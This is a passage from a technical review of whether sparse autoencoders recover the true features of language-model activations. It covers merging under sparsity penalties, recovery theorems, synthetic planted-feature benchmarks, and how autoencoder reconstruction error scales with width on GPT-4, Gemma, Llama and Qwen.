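| 10 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.71 |

The learned direction drifts steadily as the features become more closely tied, so merging doesn't cause abrupt failure by itself. For a single pair, a matched fraction with a cutoff of 0.95 would still drop suddenly, at about 13 solo appearances per 100 joint ones. Across a dictionary, pairs would cross that point at different times, so the average would decline gradually. Merging could still get worse with scale if larger models store more specialised features alongside the general features those depend on.

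Extra width doesn't solve the problem. If a hundred features at right angles are all active at strength 1, coding them separately gives a penalty of 100, but coding their sum with a single entry gives a penalty of only 10. Dorrell shows that for a wide enough dictionary, one of the best solutions gives every data point its own entry. No real SAE is nearly that wide, but a wider SAE can give more of its entries to common combinations of features.

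A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so this comparison doesn't apply to it. If it may use two entries per token, both dictionaries in the example have zero loss, so the loss doesn't favour the true one. If it may use only one, the halfway entry can reconstruct the joint tokens but the true dictionary can't. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a blog post with experiments on a toy model, argues that an SAE with too few active entries mixes correlated features in this way, and that too many also give wrong directions. The designer would therefore need to know k before training the SAE.

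### Right direction, wrong activity

In the two-feature example, the halfway entry has the wrong direction for feature 2 but fires exactly when feature 2 is active. The other entry has the right direction for feature 1 but does not fire whenever feature 2 is active. Only the entry for feature 1 would therefore pass a test based on cosines, and only the entry for feature 2 would pass a test based on when the entries fire.

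*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) shows that recovering a feature's direction doesn't generally imply recovering its pattern of activity, or vice versa. The two coincide only under special conditions, such as when events with a single active feature dominate.

The paper studies the loss with unlimited data, which separates problems caused by the training objective from problems caused by the data or the optimiser. The objective alone is enough to cause merging and splitting (one feature divided among several entries). Absorption arises when the method selects entries one after another, because each choice changes what remains for the next entry to explain. The same process can lead to different dictionaries from different random seeds. A one-pass ReLU encoder adds a separate error when it can't express the rule for when an entry should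 fire.

Training may also fail to reach the minimum. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features at right angles and two dictionary entries. One entry responds to both features and reconstructs each as an equal mixture of the two, while the other never fires. The loss is well above its minimum, but its slope is zero, so ordinary training stays there. The paper also proves that when M is larger than n, some dictionaries achieve zero loss on very sparse data without containing a single true feature.

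### Recovery when features almost never overlap

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions under which an SAE recovers everything. Their SAE uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding, with no bias or L1 penalty. They proved that when the feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the true dictionary minimises the loss, although the codes can still be badly wrong.

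In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. With true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first, which is actually the weakest. A solver could not do better here, because the second and third features partly cancel in the activation itself.

The failure in their other example is partly due to the encoder. Three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, whereas an ℓ1 solver restricted to non-negative strengths would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, finding two of the three features.

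Cui and colleagues proved that these problems disappear as the probability that any given feature is inactive approaches 1, provided all overlaps between directions are zero or negative. In that limit, the true dictionary minimises the loss and the codes are correct. If M also equals n, no other solution is as good.

The proof relies on tokens that have only one active feature. Such tokens almost never occur in a model with 100 of a million features active per token, even though each feature is inactive 99.99% of the time. If features fire independently, the average number active per token must be as low as 0.1 for 95% of the tokens with any active feature to have exactly one. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. At most 2d directions can meet this condition in d dimensions, so in 4,096 dimensions the theorem covers at most 8,192 features.

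We can therefore conclude almost nothing about large language models from the theorem. Its conditions are sufficient for recovery, but a model that violates them may still have recoverable features. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) instead look for an SAE training method with a theoretical basis for recovery.

### Levine's open problem

In September 2026, Levine posed the missing theorem as an open problem. In this problem, activations follow the standard model y = Φx + ξ, but the active features are correlated. A learner chooses a dictionary with unit-length columns to minimise reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The question is when every minimiser recovers the true directions, up to order and scale, and when it instead merges features that occur together. The answer should depend on the coherence, the sparsity, the number of samples and the correlations.

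The two-feature calculation above covers only the case of zero coherence, no noise and unlimited samples. A general solution could help the forecast by showing whether features merge separately or together. If merging depends mainly on how often each pair co-occurs, features will disappear from the dictionary one by one as models grow. If it depends mainly on k or on the coherence of the whole dictionary, many features could merge at nearly the same model size. Even a general solution would describe only the minimum of the loss, and an SAE could still miss that minimum during training or be unable to compute the codes in one pass.

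## Testing trained autoencoders on data with known features

To test which dictionary a trained SAE learns, researchers make artificial activations from features they chose, train an SAE on the activations alone, and compare the learned directions with the chosen features. Theorems about the best possible dictionary don't answer this question. In most of these tests, SAEs recover far less than an iterative solver given the true dictionary, and their performance doesn't drop abruptly where the solver's does. This may only be because the SAEs were recovering little even before that point.

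### Building a planted-feature test

The planted activations usually follow the standard model, with random feature directions and random strengths. The score is one of the recovery measures described earlier.

A low score on its own is hard to interpret. The task may be impossible, the dictionary may be wrong, the encoder may be too weak to use a good dictionary, or training may have stopped too early. Controls can separate these causes:

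| Control | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Iterative solver with the true dictionary | Whether the activations hold enough information to find the codes |
| Iterative solver with the SAE's dictionary | Whether a better encoder would rescue the SAE |
| One-pass reader trained on the true codes | Whether a single pass can read these features at all |
| Longer training or another optimiser | Whether the SAE was still improving |
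| More samples | Whether the SAE saw too few examples of each feature |
| Untrained SAE | What score chance alone produces |

The last control matters because even an SAE that has learned nothing will partly match the true features by chance. If its 256 directions in 64 dimensions are random, the closest match to a typical true feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.34.

Chanin built SAEs with random weights as controls for the low end of the scale, and a perfect SAE that returns the exact strengths of 4,096 true features for the high end. Another control shuffles a trained SAE's decoder directions among its entries. The set of directions stays the same, so a test that compares only directions would score the shuffled SAE the same as the original, even though its entries now fire for the wrong features.

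### A jump for the solver, a plateau for the SAEs

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the most complete set of these controls. The hardest samples in their data have exactly k active features, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. They varied d for 50, 100 and 200 features, with k at 3, 5 or 10.

Given the true dictionary, the iterative solver jumped to nearly perfect recovery at about d = 2k ln(n/k), and the jump became sharper as n grew, as theory predicts. Classical dictionary learning by alternating minimisation followed the same curve but needed more dimensions. The SAEs' correlation rose a little with d and then levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5 without any jump, even where the solver was nearly perfect.

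A rough calculation suggests that the single pass causes some of the shortfall, but that most of it comes from what the SAEs learned. In one of the paper's settings, with 100 features, 10 active and 47 dimensions, a one-pass encoder with the best weights and cut-offs could reach a correlation of about 0.85 if the interference follows a bell curve.

A shortage of data doesn't explain the poor recovery either, at least in this setting. Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the training set from 100 samples to 100,000. TopK and ReLU SAEs improved only slightly, to between 0.35 and 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. Classical dictionary learning was nearly perfect with 1,000 samples.

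Their experiment with more features is harder to interpret. The solver with the true dictionary stayed at 0.95 or better throughout, while classical dictionary learning fell to about 0.3 with the number of samples fixed at 5,000. The counting limit from the previous section requires more samples than features, so no method could have recovered the dictionary exactly at 5,000 or 10,000 features. The drop shows what happens when there are too few samples for the number of features, which could well happen with real models, but it isn't evidence that dictionary learning fails at large n when there are enough data.

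### Swapping the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with an iterative solver, which hardly helped. The SAE's own codes and the solver's codes both had correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for classical dictionary learning at the sizes where it worked. Starting the solver from the SAE's codes made no difference after 100 steps.

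The solver's sparsity penalty was 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs, a possible flaw, so the researchers tried a wide range of penalties. With 5,000 features, the best penalty raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with about 0.95 for the true dictionary. The vectors the SAEs learned had the right lengths but the wrong directions.

TopK was an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, its learned directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and the solver reached a correlation of about 0.87 when using the TopK dictionary. In the experiment that varied the amount of data, also with 100 features, the TopK SAE's own codes never exceeded a correlation of about 0.45. If the two experiments are comparable, this SAE's main problem was its encoder, which is the opposite of the paper's general conclusion. About half of the entries the SAE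 activated were correct.

A more powerful encoder brings a different risk, that it will fail on combinations of features absent from its training data. In a toy case with three features in two dimensions, the researchers gave the SAE's encoder an extra layer and trained the SAE on two of the three possible pairs. It recovered the codes almost perfectly for those two pairs, but it encoded activations from the third pair as if they came from the first two. An iterative solver handled the third pair correctly.

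### The check on Pythia and Gemma

Real activations don't come with a true dictionary, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how useful the codes were. They trained simple classifiers on eight text datasets, using activations from two small language models. Average accuracy was:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE codes | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Raw activations | 92.2% | 95.6% |
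| Codes from classical dictionary learning | 92.4% | 95.8% |

Classical dictionary learning performed better on both models, as in the smaller synthetic tests. But the margins are tiny, and a classifier can do well with badly mixed features. The Pythia SAEs also trained on only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than usual. The check shows that the slower method can run with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, but provides almost no evidence about whether either method found the models' features.

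### Almost perfect reconstruction without the features

Plascencia's experiment follows a protocol that Levine published as another open problem. The data contain 256 planted features in 64 dimensions. Each ordinary feature is active in one in 32 samples, with a strength between 1 and 2, so about eight are active at once. In some runs, up to half of the features are "children" that appear only when a specific "parent" is active. The protocol varies the share of such pairs, the L1 penalty and the SAE's width, giving 165 combinations with 20 runs each.

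In the protocol, Levine expected SAEs to either recover the features or merge the paired ones, since merging can lower the training loss. Plascencia did 200 runs under the exact protocol, covering ten of the combinations, and found neither outcome. No entry counted as a merge, meaning one close to a weighted sum of two features but not close to either feature alone. Across all 200 runs, only 0.42% of the features had their own learned direction at a cosine of 0.95 or better.

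The reconstruction error was still at most about 0.1% of the activation's squared length. The codes explain how this was possible. They had 10 to 28 times as many active entries, as a share of the dictionary, as the true codes. That means roughly 75 to 125 entries firing to describe an activation with only 64 numbers. With more active entries than dimensions, an SAE can rebuild almost any activation without using the true features. (The count includes entries with extremely small values, so fewer may have mattered in practice.)

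Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase and tested some simpler explanations for it. Doubling the training time in the best-aligned setting at the standard width raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. The protocol is unusual in computing each training step from all 262,144 samples, so Plascencia also tried ordinary training on small random batches. This was about 64 times faster and reached the same plateau.

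The faster method made it possible to run the full grid, another 3,300 SAEs. None recovered all the features, and none merged any. A third had only 128 entries and could not have held all 256 features, but the wider ones also failed to recover them all. The best setting matched an average of 4.6% of the features.

The result held even when no features came in parent-child pairs, so merging can't be the main cause. The task was also possible in principle, since by the exact curve for an iterative solver, the limit is about 17 active features in 64 dimensions, twice the average here. A one-pass reader with ideal weights would make more mistakes than the solver. Its F1 would be roughly 0.75 by a Gaussian estimate, still far better than that of codes with ten times too many active entries.

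These results may not generalise far. All the runs used a plain ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, rather than a newer variant, and shared one random draw of the feature directions. With eight features active in 64 dimensions, the activations were denser than in many toy studies or in a language model with 100 features active in 4,096 dimensions. Plascencia did not run an iterative solver on the SAEs' dictionaries, so the experiment can't separate bad directions from bad encoding as cleanly as the encoder swap did.

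Width may be the most useful lead. In one direct comparison, doubling the SAE from 256 to 512 entries raised the matched share from 0.1% to 3.6%. The share was still very low, but the increase was larger than any change produced by the penalty or the pairing of features.

### Settings in which SAEs do find the features

Other experiments have been more successful, usually with TopK. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. They gave every SAE the correct width and number of active features. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, judged by the learned direction closest to each. With a BatchTopK SAE, only three of the 3,200 features had a learned direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also failed.

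This result is somewhat at odds with the thresholds. With 20 active features, an iterative solver given the true dictionary would need about 135 dimensions, but there were only 100. The TopK SAE apparently learned the directions from activations that were mostly beyond the solver's limit. A plausible explanation is that errors in individual codes average out over many samples, leaving the right directions. The calculations in the previous section suggested that dictionary recovery would fail before code recovery, but they assumed a particular algorithm and a limited number of samples.

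If the codes are ambiguous, however, a researcher could know the correct direction for every feature and still be unable to tell from those activations which features are active.

The success also depended on the features being equally common. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other SAEs 7–9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. The SAEs found mainly the most common features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict sparsity limit on every sample. But they found no comparable advantage on real activations, and suspect the advantage comes from the simplified data.

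Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) found another favourable case in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. They created pairs of artificial networks that stored the same features in different directions, and trained a TopK SAE on each network's activations. They measured how well the SAE codes from one network predicted the other's activations. Above about k ln(n/k) dimensions, the SAEs did almost as well as a benchmark that had learned from the true features. With fewer dimensions, both the SAEs and the benchmark did worse.

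This looks more like the behaviour that compressed sensing predicts. But the score comes from a linear regression, which can combine many SAE entries to make each prediction, so an SAE that mixed several features in each entry could still score well. The experiment shows that the codes kept the information about the features, which is weaker than showing that the SAE recovered them one by one.

### Matched directions that never fire

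An autoencoder can match a feature's direction almost perfectly and still be useless for detecting that feature. Bal (2026) tested this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy network like the one in Elhage and colleagues. The network stored 22 of 32 features in eight dimensions. A TopK SAE with four active entries matched all 22 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 in every run.

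Bal then presented each feature alone, set the matching SAE entry to zero, and measured how the network's output changed. Zeroing the entry had the expected effect for 20 of the 22 features. It had no effect for the other two, because the entry never fired when the feature was present. Both of these matches had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

The network had stored each of these features in almost exactly the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE learned one entry for each pair. The entry can fire for only one of the two features, but a cosine test that ignores signs counts both as found. A researcher who tested the entry only by steering would also miss the problem, because it can steer the network in either direction.

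The audit's abstract reports a much higher figure, stating that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 cutoff in a deliberately poor SAE were inert. That figure needs some care because the detailed results show that 17 of the 22 closest entries never fired, but Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the cutoff. A more controlled rerun found three inert matches among the 18 that passed. The poor SAE's results also varied widely between runs, as the same settings matched only about 11% of the features in earlier runs but 18 of 22 in the rerun.

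Bal repeated the audit on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts defined by example prompts. Only seven had a close match, and one of those matches was inert. This shows that the problem can occur in a real model, but seven matches are too few to estimate how common it is.

Random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost never opposite, so this failure should be rare in most planted-feature tests. But trained networks can store features in opposite pairs, so a recovery test on them should also check whether the matched entry fires.

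### A larger and more realistic benchmark

The synthetic benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is much closer in size to a small language model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. Some features are far more common than others, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. The researchers estimate that the benchmark's feature directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

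None of the five SAE types the researchers tested recovered every feature. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, had an average F1 of about 0.88. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the true labels of the 4,096 most common features, and these averaged 0.974. Each classifier uses one inner product and one cut-off, just as an SAE entry can. A single pass with the right weights is therefore good enough on this benchmark, and the SAEs fell short because they didn't learn those weights.

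They also tried a matching-pursuit SAE, which works more like an iterative solver than a standard encoder does. It chooses entries one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction of the five types but recovered features poorly. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse, apparently because it used accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations. This result and the encoder swap suggest that a stronger encoder alone is unlikely to fix poor recovery.

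The same experiment comes close to a direct test for a cliff. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied d from 256 to 1,536 and kept the features otherwise unchanged. The exact curve puts the solver's threshold at about 284 dimensions, so only the narrowest setting falls below it. They report that most SAEs explained less variance as d decreased, but they describe no sudden failure. The scores could hide a cliff, because they average over features with very different frequencies and samples with different numbers of active features. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many entries as there were features, so they mixed features even when d was large.

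### Too little recovery to lose

If the solver's threshold controlled how well today's SAEs perform, the tests inside it should have gone better than the tests outside it. They didn't:

| Test | Features (n) | Average k | Dimensions (d) | Dimensions a solver needs | SAE result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, data experiment | 100 | 10 | 47 | 33 | Correlation of 0.45 or less |
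| Plascencia | 256 | 8 | 64 | 37 | At most 4.6% matched |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 135 | 99.9% found by TopK, almost none by BatchTopK |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 284 | F1 of 0.88 at best |

In the second row, the average k is for the setting without parent-child pairs. The solver's requirement comes from the exact curve. The scores use different measures, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the only test outside the threshold succeeded and some well inside it failed, which shows that the type of SAE and the data can matter more than the distance to the threshold.

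Trained SAEs may not fail abruptly because they already perform far below the achievable limit. For the weaker SAEs, this nearly follows from the working definition of abrupt failure, since an SAE whose correlation never exceeds 0.5 has no room for the required drop. Plascencia's SAEs had slightly more room. With the chance level subtracted, their median cosines were between 20% and 60% of the possible range, but most settings still scored too low for a qualifying drop. Their flat or gradual curves are therefore poor evidence that SAEs have no failure threshold.

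That explanation doesn't cover every SAE. The TopK SAEs that recovered nearly all the features had many they could lose, as did the better SAEs on the larger benchmark. The results from Liu and colleagues suggest that some of these SAEs get worse near the compressed-sensing line, although a regression score can't show whether individual features disappear abruptly. Classical dictionary learning also changed abruptly in the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. A method that gets closer to the achievable limit may therefore recover more features but also be more likely to fail suddenly when a model crosses that limit.

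The missing experiment would start with an SAE that recovers nearly all features, then raise k past the threshold while holding d and n fixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied k but never crossed the threshold. The forecasting question proposed earlier does cross it, but specifies a BatchTopK SAE, the type that failed almost completely on the 3,200-feature test. That SAE may still start well, because the question's data are much easier at k = 8. Running the test with a TopK SAE too would reduce the risk that it ends in "never recovered" without testing for a cliff.

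## Reading the scaling curves of autoencoders on language models

Researchers who train SAEs on real language models have no true features to compare against, so they mostly plot how reconstruction error falls as the SAE gets wider. A few studies also vary the language model.

### The scaling law for GPT-4

Later work mostly builds on a law from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They took activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, and trained TopK SAEs of different widths until the error stopped improving. On their scale, an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. With k as the number of entries the SAE may use on each token, their fitted law is:

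L(M, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k · ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and the second is the floor. For k = 50 the law becomes

L(M) ≈ 1.68 · M^(−0.181) + 0.19

| Width (M) | Removable error | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 10 million | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 100 million | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
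| 1 billion | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Each tenfold increase in width cuts the removable error by about a third. Shrinking that error to a tenth of the floor would take roughly 50 billion entries, and the SAE would still leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained. At least the last two rows are extrapolations, since the widest SAE in the study had 16 million entries.

Increasing the number of active entries per token (k) lowers the error more than increasing the width does. At a million entries, raising k from 50 to 100 lowers the error from 0.33 to 0.29, about as much as making the SAE six times wider. Most of that gain comes from the first term, since the floor falls by only 6% when k doubles. At that rate, halving the floor would take about 3,500 times as many active entries.

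This slow decline may be a clue to how many features are active in the network itself. If 100 equally strong features were active with almost no overlap, an SAE with a perfect dictionary would leave half the variance unexplained using 50 entries and none using 100. A floor that shrinks as k^(−0.085) looks more like a long tail of ever fainter features with no natural end. If so, the network has no single true k to put into the threshold formulas. But the floor could also have other causes, such as noise or curved features.

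The law applies only when k is far below d, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues saw the trends start to bend at about k = 256 and break at 512. The SAEs there had many entries that fired on a large share of tokens, and they were worse at detecting known attributes than SAEs with smaller k, even though a larger k makes reconstruction easier. This is a real change of regime in SAEs trained on a language model, but it came from raising k, not from using a larger model.

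### The largest training runs

The 16-million-entry SAE was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Only 7% of its entries never fired, compared with about two-thirds in the 34-million-entry SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet mentioned earlier. Gao and colleagues attribute their low figure to a better starting point for the encoder and an extra loss term that trains inactive entries.

They also replaced GPT-4's activations with this SAE's reconstructions. By one common measure, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But that measure compares the damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well. The prediction loss with the reconstructions matched that expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

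This SAE isn't part of the fitted law because the team lacked the resources to train it until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for that grew roughly as M^0.65. This is slower than the growth in the number of entries, so the average entry fires less than half as many times during training after each tenfold increase in width. Gao and colleagues note that this pattern can't continue indefinitely, because each entry would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

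Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, studied how many distinct activations an SAE needs if it can reuse them. They trained 96 SAEs with k = 32 on Llama-3.1 8B, at widths from 16,000 to 128,000 entries. With the largest training budget, every width needed about 1,250 distinct activations per entry, and adding more gave no noticeable improvement.

That rule works for SAEs with 128,000 features but might fail at 10 million, because the theoretical requirement from Kabashima and colleagues, n²/d, grows with the square of the number of features. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, it exceeds 1,250 activations per feature at about 5 million features, fewer than in the largest dictionaries already trained. The theory assumes random directions and random codes, so 5 million is only a rough guide.

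### Larger language models are harder to reconstruct

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture, keeping k at 32. For larger language models, the SAE had to be wider to reach the same error, and its error fell more slowly as width increased.

A small drop in the exponent greatly increases the width an SAE needs. Halving the removable error takes 46 times the width if the exponent is 0.181, about 100 times at 0.15 and about 1,000 times at 0.10. If the exponent keeps falling as models grow, researchers could run out of computing power for wide enough SAEs without seeing a sudden failure.

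Koriagin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Qwen3 family. At a width of 32,000 and k = 32, their SAEs explained 79.6% of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B and 74.3% in Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many dimensions. They trained only once per setting, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A loss of five points over one doubling of d is gradual, but it is weak evidence about the next doubling. Under the working definition of abrupt failure, a collapse can follow a doubling with a loss of up to ten points.

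Both studies also held the SAE's k fixed while the language model grew. If larger models have more features active at once, 32 entries will cover a smaller share of them, and the error will rise even if every feature is perfectly recoverable. To separate this effect from worse recovery, researchers would have to raise k and M along with model size.

### Error that width does not remove

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted the best linear map from the activation y to the SAE's error, y − ŷ, which is the part of the activation that the SAE misses. They call the part of the error predicted by this map linear error and the rest nonlinear error. A feature that the SAE hasn't learned should appear mostly in the linear error, because a linear map can approximately recover the feature's strength from the activation.

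On average, about half of the error was linear. In a middle layer of each of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, wider SAEs had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a fixed k. The nonlinear error fell somewhat in other layers, although those layers had fewer SAEs to compare. Engels and colleagues assume that the nonlinear error would also stay constant in much wider SAEs.

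When the researchers kept the SAE's dictionary but chose the active entries with an iterative method, the total error fell by only 3–5% and the nonlinear error barely changed. This matches the result of the encoder swap on synthetic data, but on Gemma the researchers could measure only reconstruction, so a better encoder might still have found more of the right features.

The nonlinear error doesn't appear to consist of features that a wider SAE would recover. A new SAE trained on it alone left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and the new SAE's entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear error also worsened the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, as the linear error did.

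Constant nonlinear error is at best weak evidence that these models are already past the recovery threshold, where extra width wouldn't help. Engels and colleagues also found that wide SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as narrow ones, as one would expect if some tokens have too many active features. But noise or curved features would have much the same effect.

### Curvature and the floor

Gao and colleagues didn't expect a floor, since a wide enough SAE can reconstruct anything, even with k = 1. They suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, down to pure noise. When they trained SAEs on random noise in 768 dimensions, the width exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 Small. At an exponent of 0.04, error falls by only 9% when the width grows tenfold, so on most plots it would look like a floor.

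*The Geometric Wall* proposes curvature as another cause. If activations lie on a curved surface, a few straight directions can match it only locally. For example, if the points lie on a circle of radius 1 and an SAE may use one entry per point, eight evenly spaced entries leave an error of 5%, 16 leave 1.3% and 32 leave 0.3%. The extra entries improve the reconstruction without finding any new feature.

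The study covers 844 public SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it estimates how quickly error falls with width (the width exponent), how many dimensions the activations vary in locally (the intrinsic dimension), and how strongly the surface they lie on curves. Curvature was the best single predictor of the width exponent, explaining 98% of the variation between held-out layers in the 2B model and 87% in the 9B model. Because neighbouring layers resemble each other, the study also held out whole blocks of layers. Dimension and curvature together still predicted the exponents well, but formulas based only on a layer's depth did badly.

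Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so the researchers used 150 synthetic surfaces to separate their effects. Intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width on these surfaces, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest width, and dimension explained 23%. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

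The synthetic results are good evidence that curvature can produce something that looks like a floor, although the "floor" there is the error at 4,096 entries. The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Most layers had SAEs at only two widths, too few to fit a floor, so the researchers could estimate one at just six layers. At those layers, higher floors went with more curvature and higher dimension.

According to an appendix, curvature leaves some error even with infinitely many entries. That seems wrong, because each entry has to cover a smaller patch of the surface as entries are added, as in the circle example. The paper's conclusion contains only the weaker claim that width reduces this error slowly over the range researchers can train. Forecasters may find it hard to tell a slow decline from a true floor anyway.

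The GPT-4 and Gemma exponents are also hard to compare directly, because the GPT-4 exponent comes from a formula with a floor and the Gemma exponents come from one without. At the same relative depth as in the GPT-4 study, the Gemma exponents were within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181. Adding a floor at three layers of Gemma 2 2B raised the exponents from 0.12–0.23 to 0.38–0.40, so much of the apparent difference between those layers came from their floors.

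### When curved features take up the width

Curved features could also make an SAE waste most of its entries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as a problem of allocating M entries among the features. Each entry can either cover a rare feature that the SAE has not covered yet or help cover a common curved feature more finely.

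In their model, the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), and m entries reduce its loss to m^(−b). The total loss is lowest when the number of entries for feature i is proportional to i^(−g), where

g = (1 + a)/(1 + b)

If a is smaller than b, g is below 1, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to M, and the loss falls as M^(−a). If b is smaller than a, the most common features keep a fixed share of the entries however wide the SAE becomes. The number of features it finds then grows only as M^(1/g), and the loss falls as M^(−b). For example, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, an SAE that is a thousand times wider finds about 160 times as many features.

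A single curved feature can take up most of an SAE's entries. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million entries in which only the most common feature was curved. When b was much smaller than a, the SAE found about 3 million features, and nearly all its other entries went to the curved one.

The loss follows a power law whether the SAE is finding new features or covering old ones more finely, so a smooth loss curve can't be used to tell which is happening.

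Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs. They measured b at about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 entries. But when they also let the strength of the feature vary, as it does in real features, the loss stopped improving after about two entries per dimension. They call this probably the strongest argument against the bad case.

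To estimate *a*, they measured how quickly firing frequencies decline from the most to the least active entries in two Gemma SAEs. The slopes were 0.57 and 0.74, which they interpret as meaning that *a* is about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because the slope in their formula is 1 + *a*. The measurements would then put *a* below zero over the measured range, which favours the good case. A more speculative estimate, from the scaling laws of language models, puts *a* between 0.07 and 0.34. Neither method measures the frequencies of true features directly.

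If an SAE used thousands of entries on one curved feature, many of its directions should be nearly identical. Few were in the Gemma SAEs that were checked. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 entries with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE examined more closely, those neighbours never fired. The evidence is far from conclusive, but it suggests that curved features don't take up most of the width of current SAEs on language models.

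### Telling a power law, a floor and a threshold apart

With SAEs at evenly spaced widths, each twice the last, a simple check is to compare how much the error changes at each step:

| Pattern | Each error divided by the one before | Each fall divided by the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with no floor | Constant | Constant |
| Power law with a floor | Rises towards 1 | Constant |
| Threshold | Close to 1 except at one step | One change is far larger than its neighbours |

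Here are the lowest errors from Koriagin and colleagues at two training budgets, with the error given as the share of variance left unexplained:

| Width | 640 million activations | 1.28 billion activations |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| 32,000 | 0.320 | 0.319 |
| 64,000 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| 128,000 | 0.289 | 0.280 |

With the larger budget, the error falls by 0.028, 0.022 and 0.017 over three successive steps. Each fall is 76–79% of the one before, while the ratio of each error to the previous one rises from 0.92 to 0.94. This pattern fits a power law with a floor, and no step shows the abrupt change expected at a threshold.

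The floor is much less certain. If each later fall is 76% of the one before, the remaining falls total about 0.053, which puts the floor at 0.23. The same calculation on the last three widths with the smaller budget gives 0.27. Halving the training raises the apparent floor by 0.04 because the widest SAEs are the furthest from fully trained. Koriagin and colleagues fitted all 96 runs together, with a separate term for limited data, and got 0.24.

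Their fit also differs from the GPT-4 law in how much it predicts more width will help. At k = 32 and a million entries, their formula predicts an error of 0.25 with unlimited data, which is almost at its floor. The GPT-4 law predicts 0.36, well above its floor of 0.20. Both could be right, since the language models and layers differ. But a steep curve with a high floor can look very similar to a shallow curve with a low floor over an eightfold range of widths, so extrapolating either one to a hundred million entries is risky.

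Undertraining also affects the Gemma results. The widest Gemma SAEs, with about a million entries, were trained on 16 billion tokens. By the GPT-4 rule for training time, they would have needed about 60 billion to be as well trained as the 16,000-entry SAEs.

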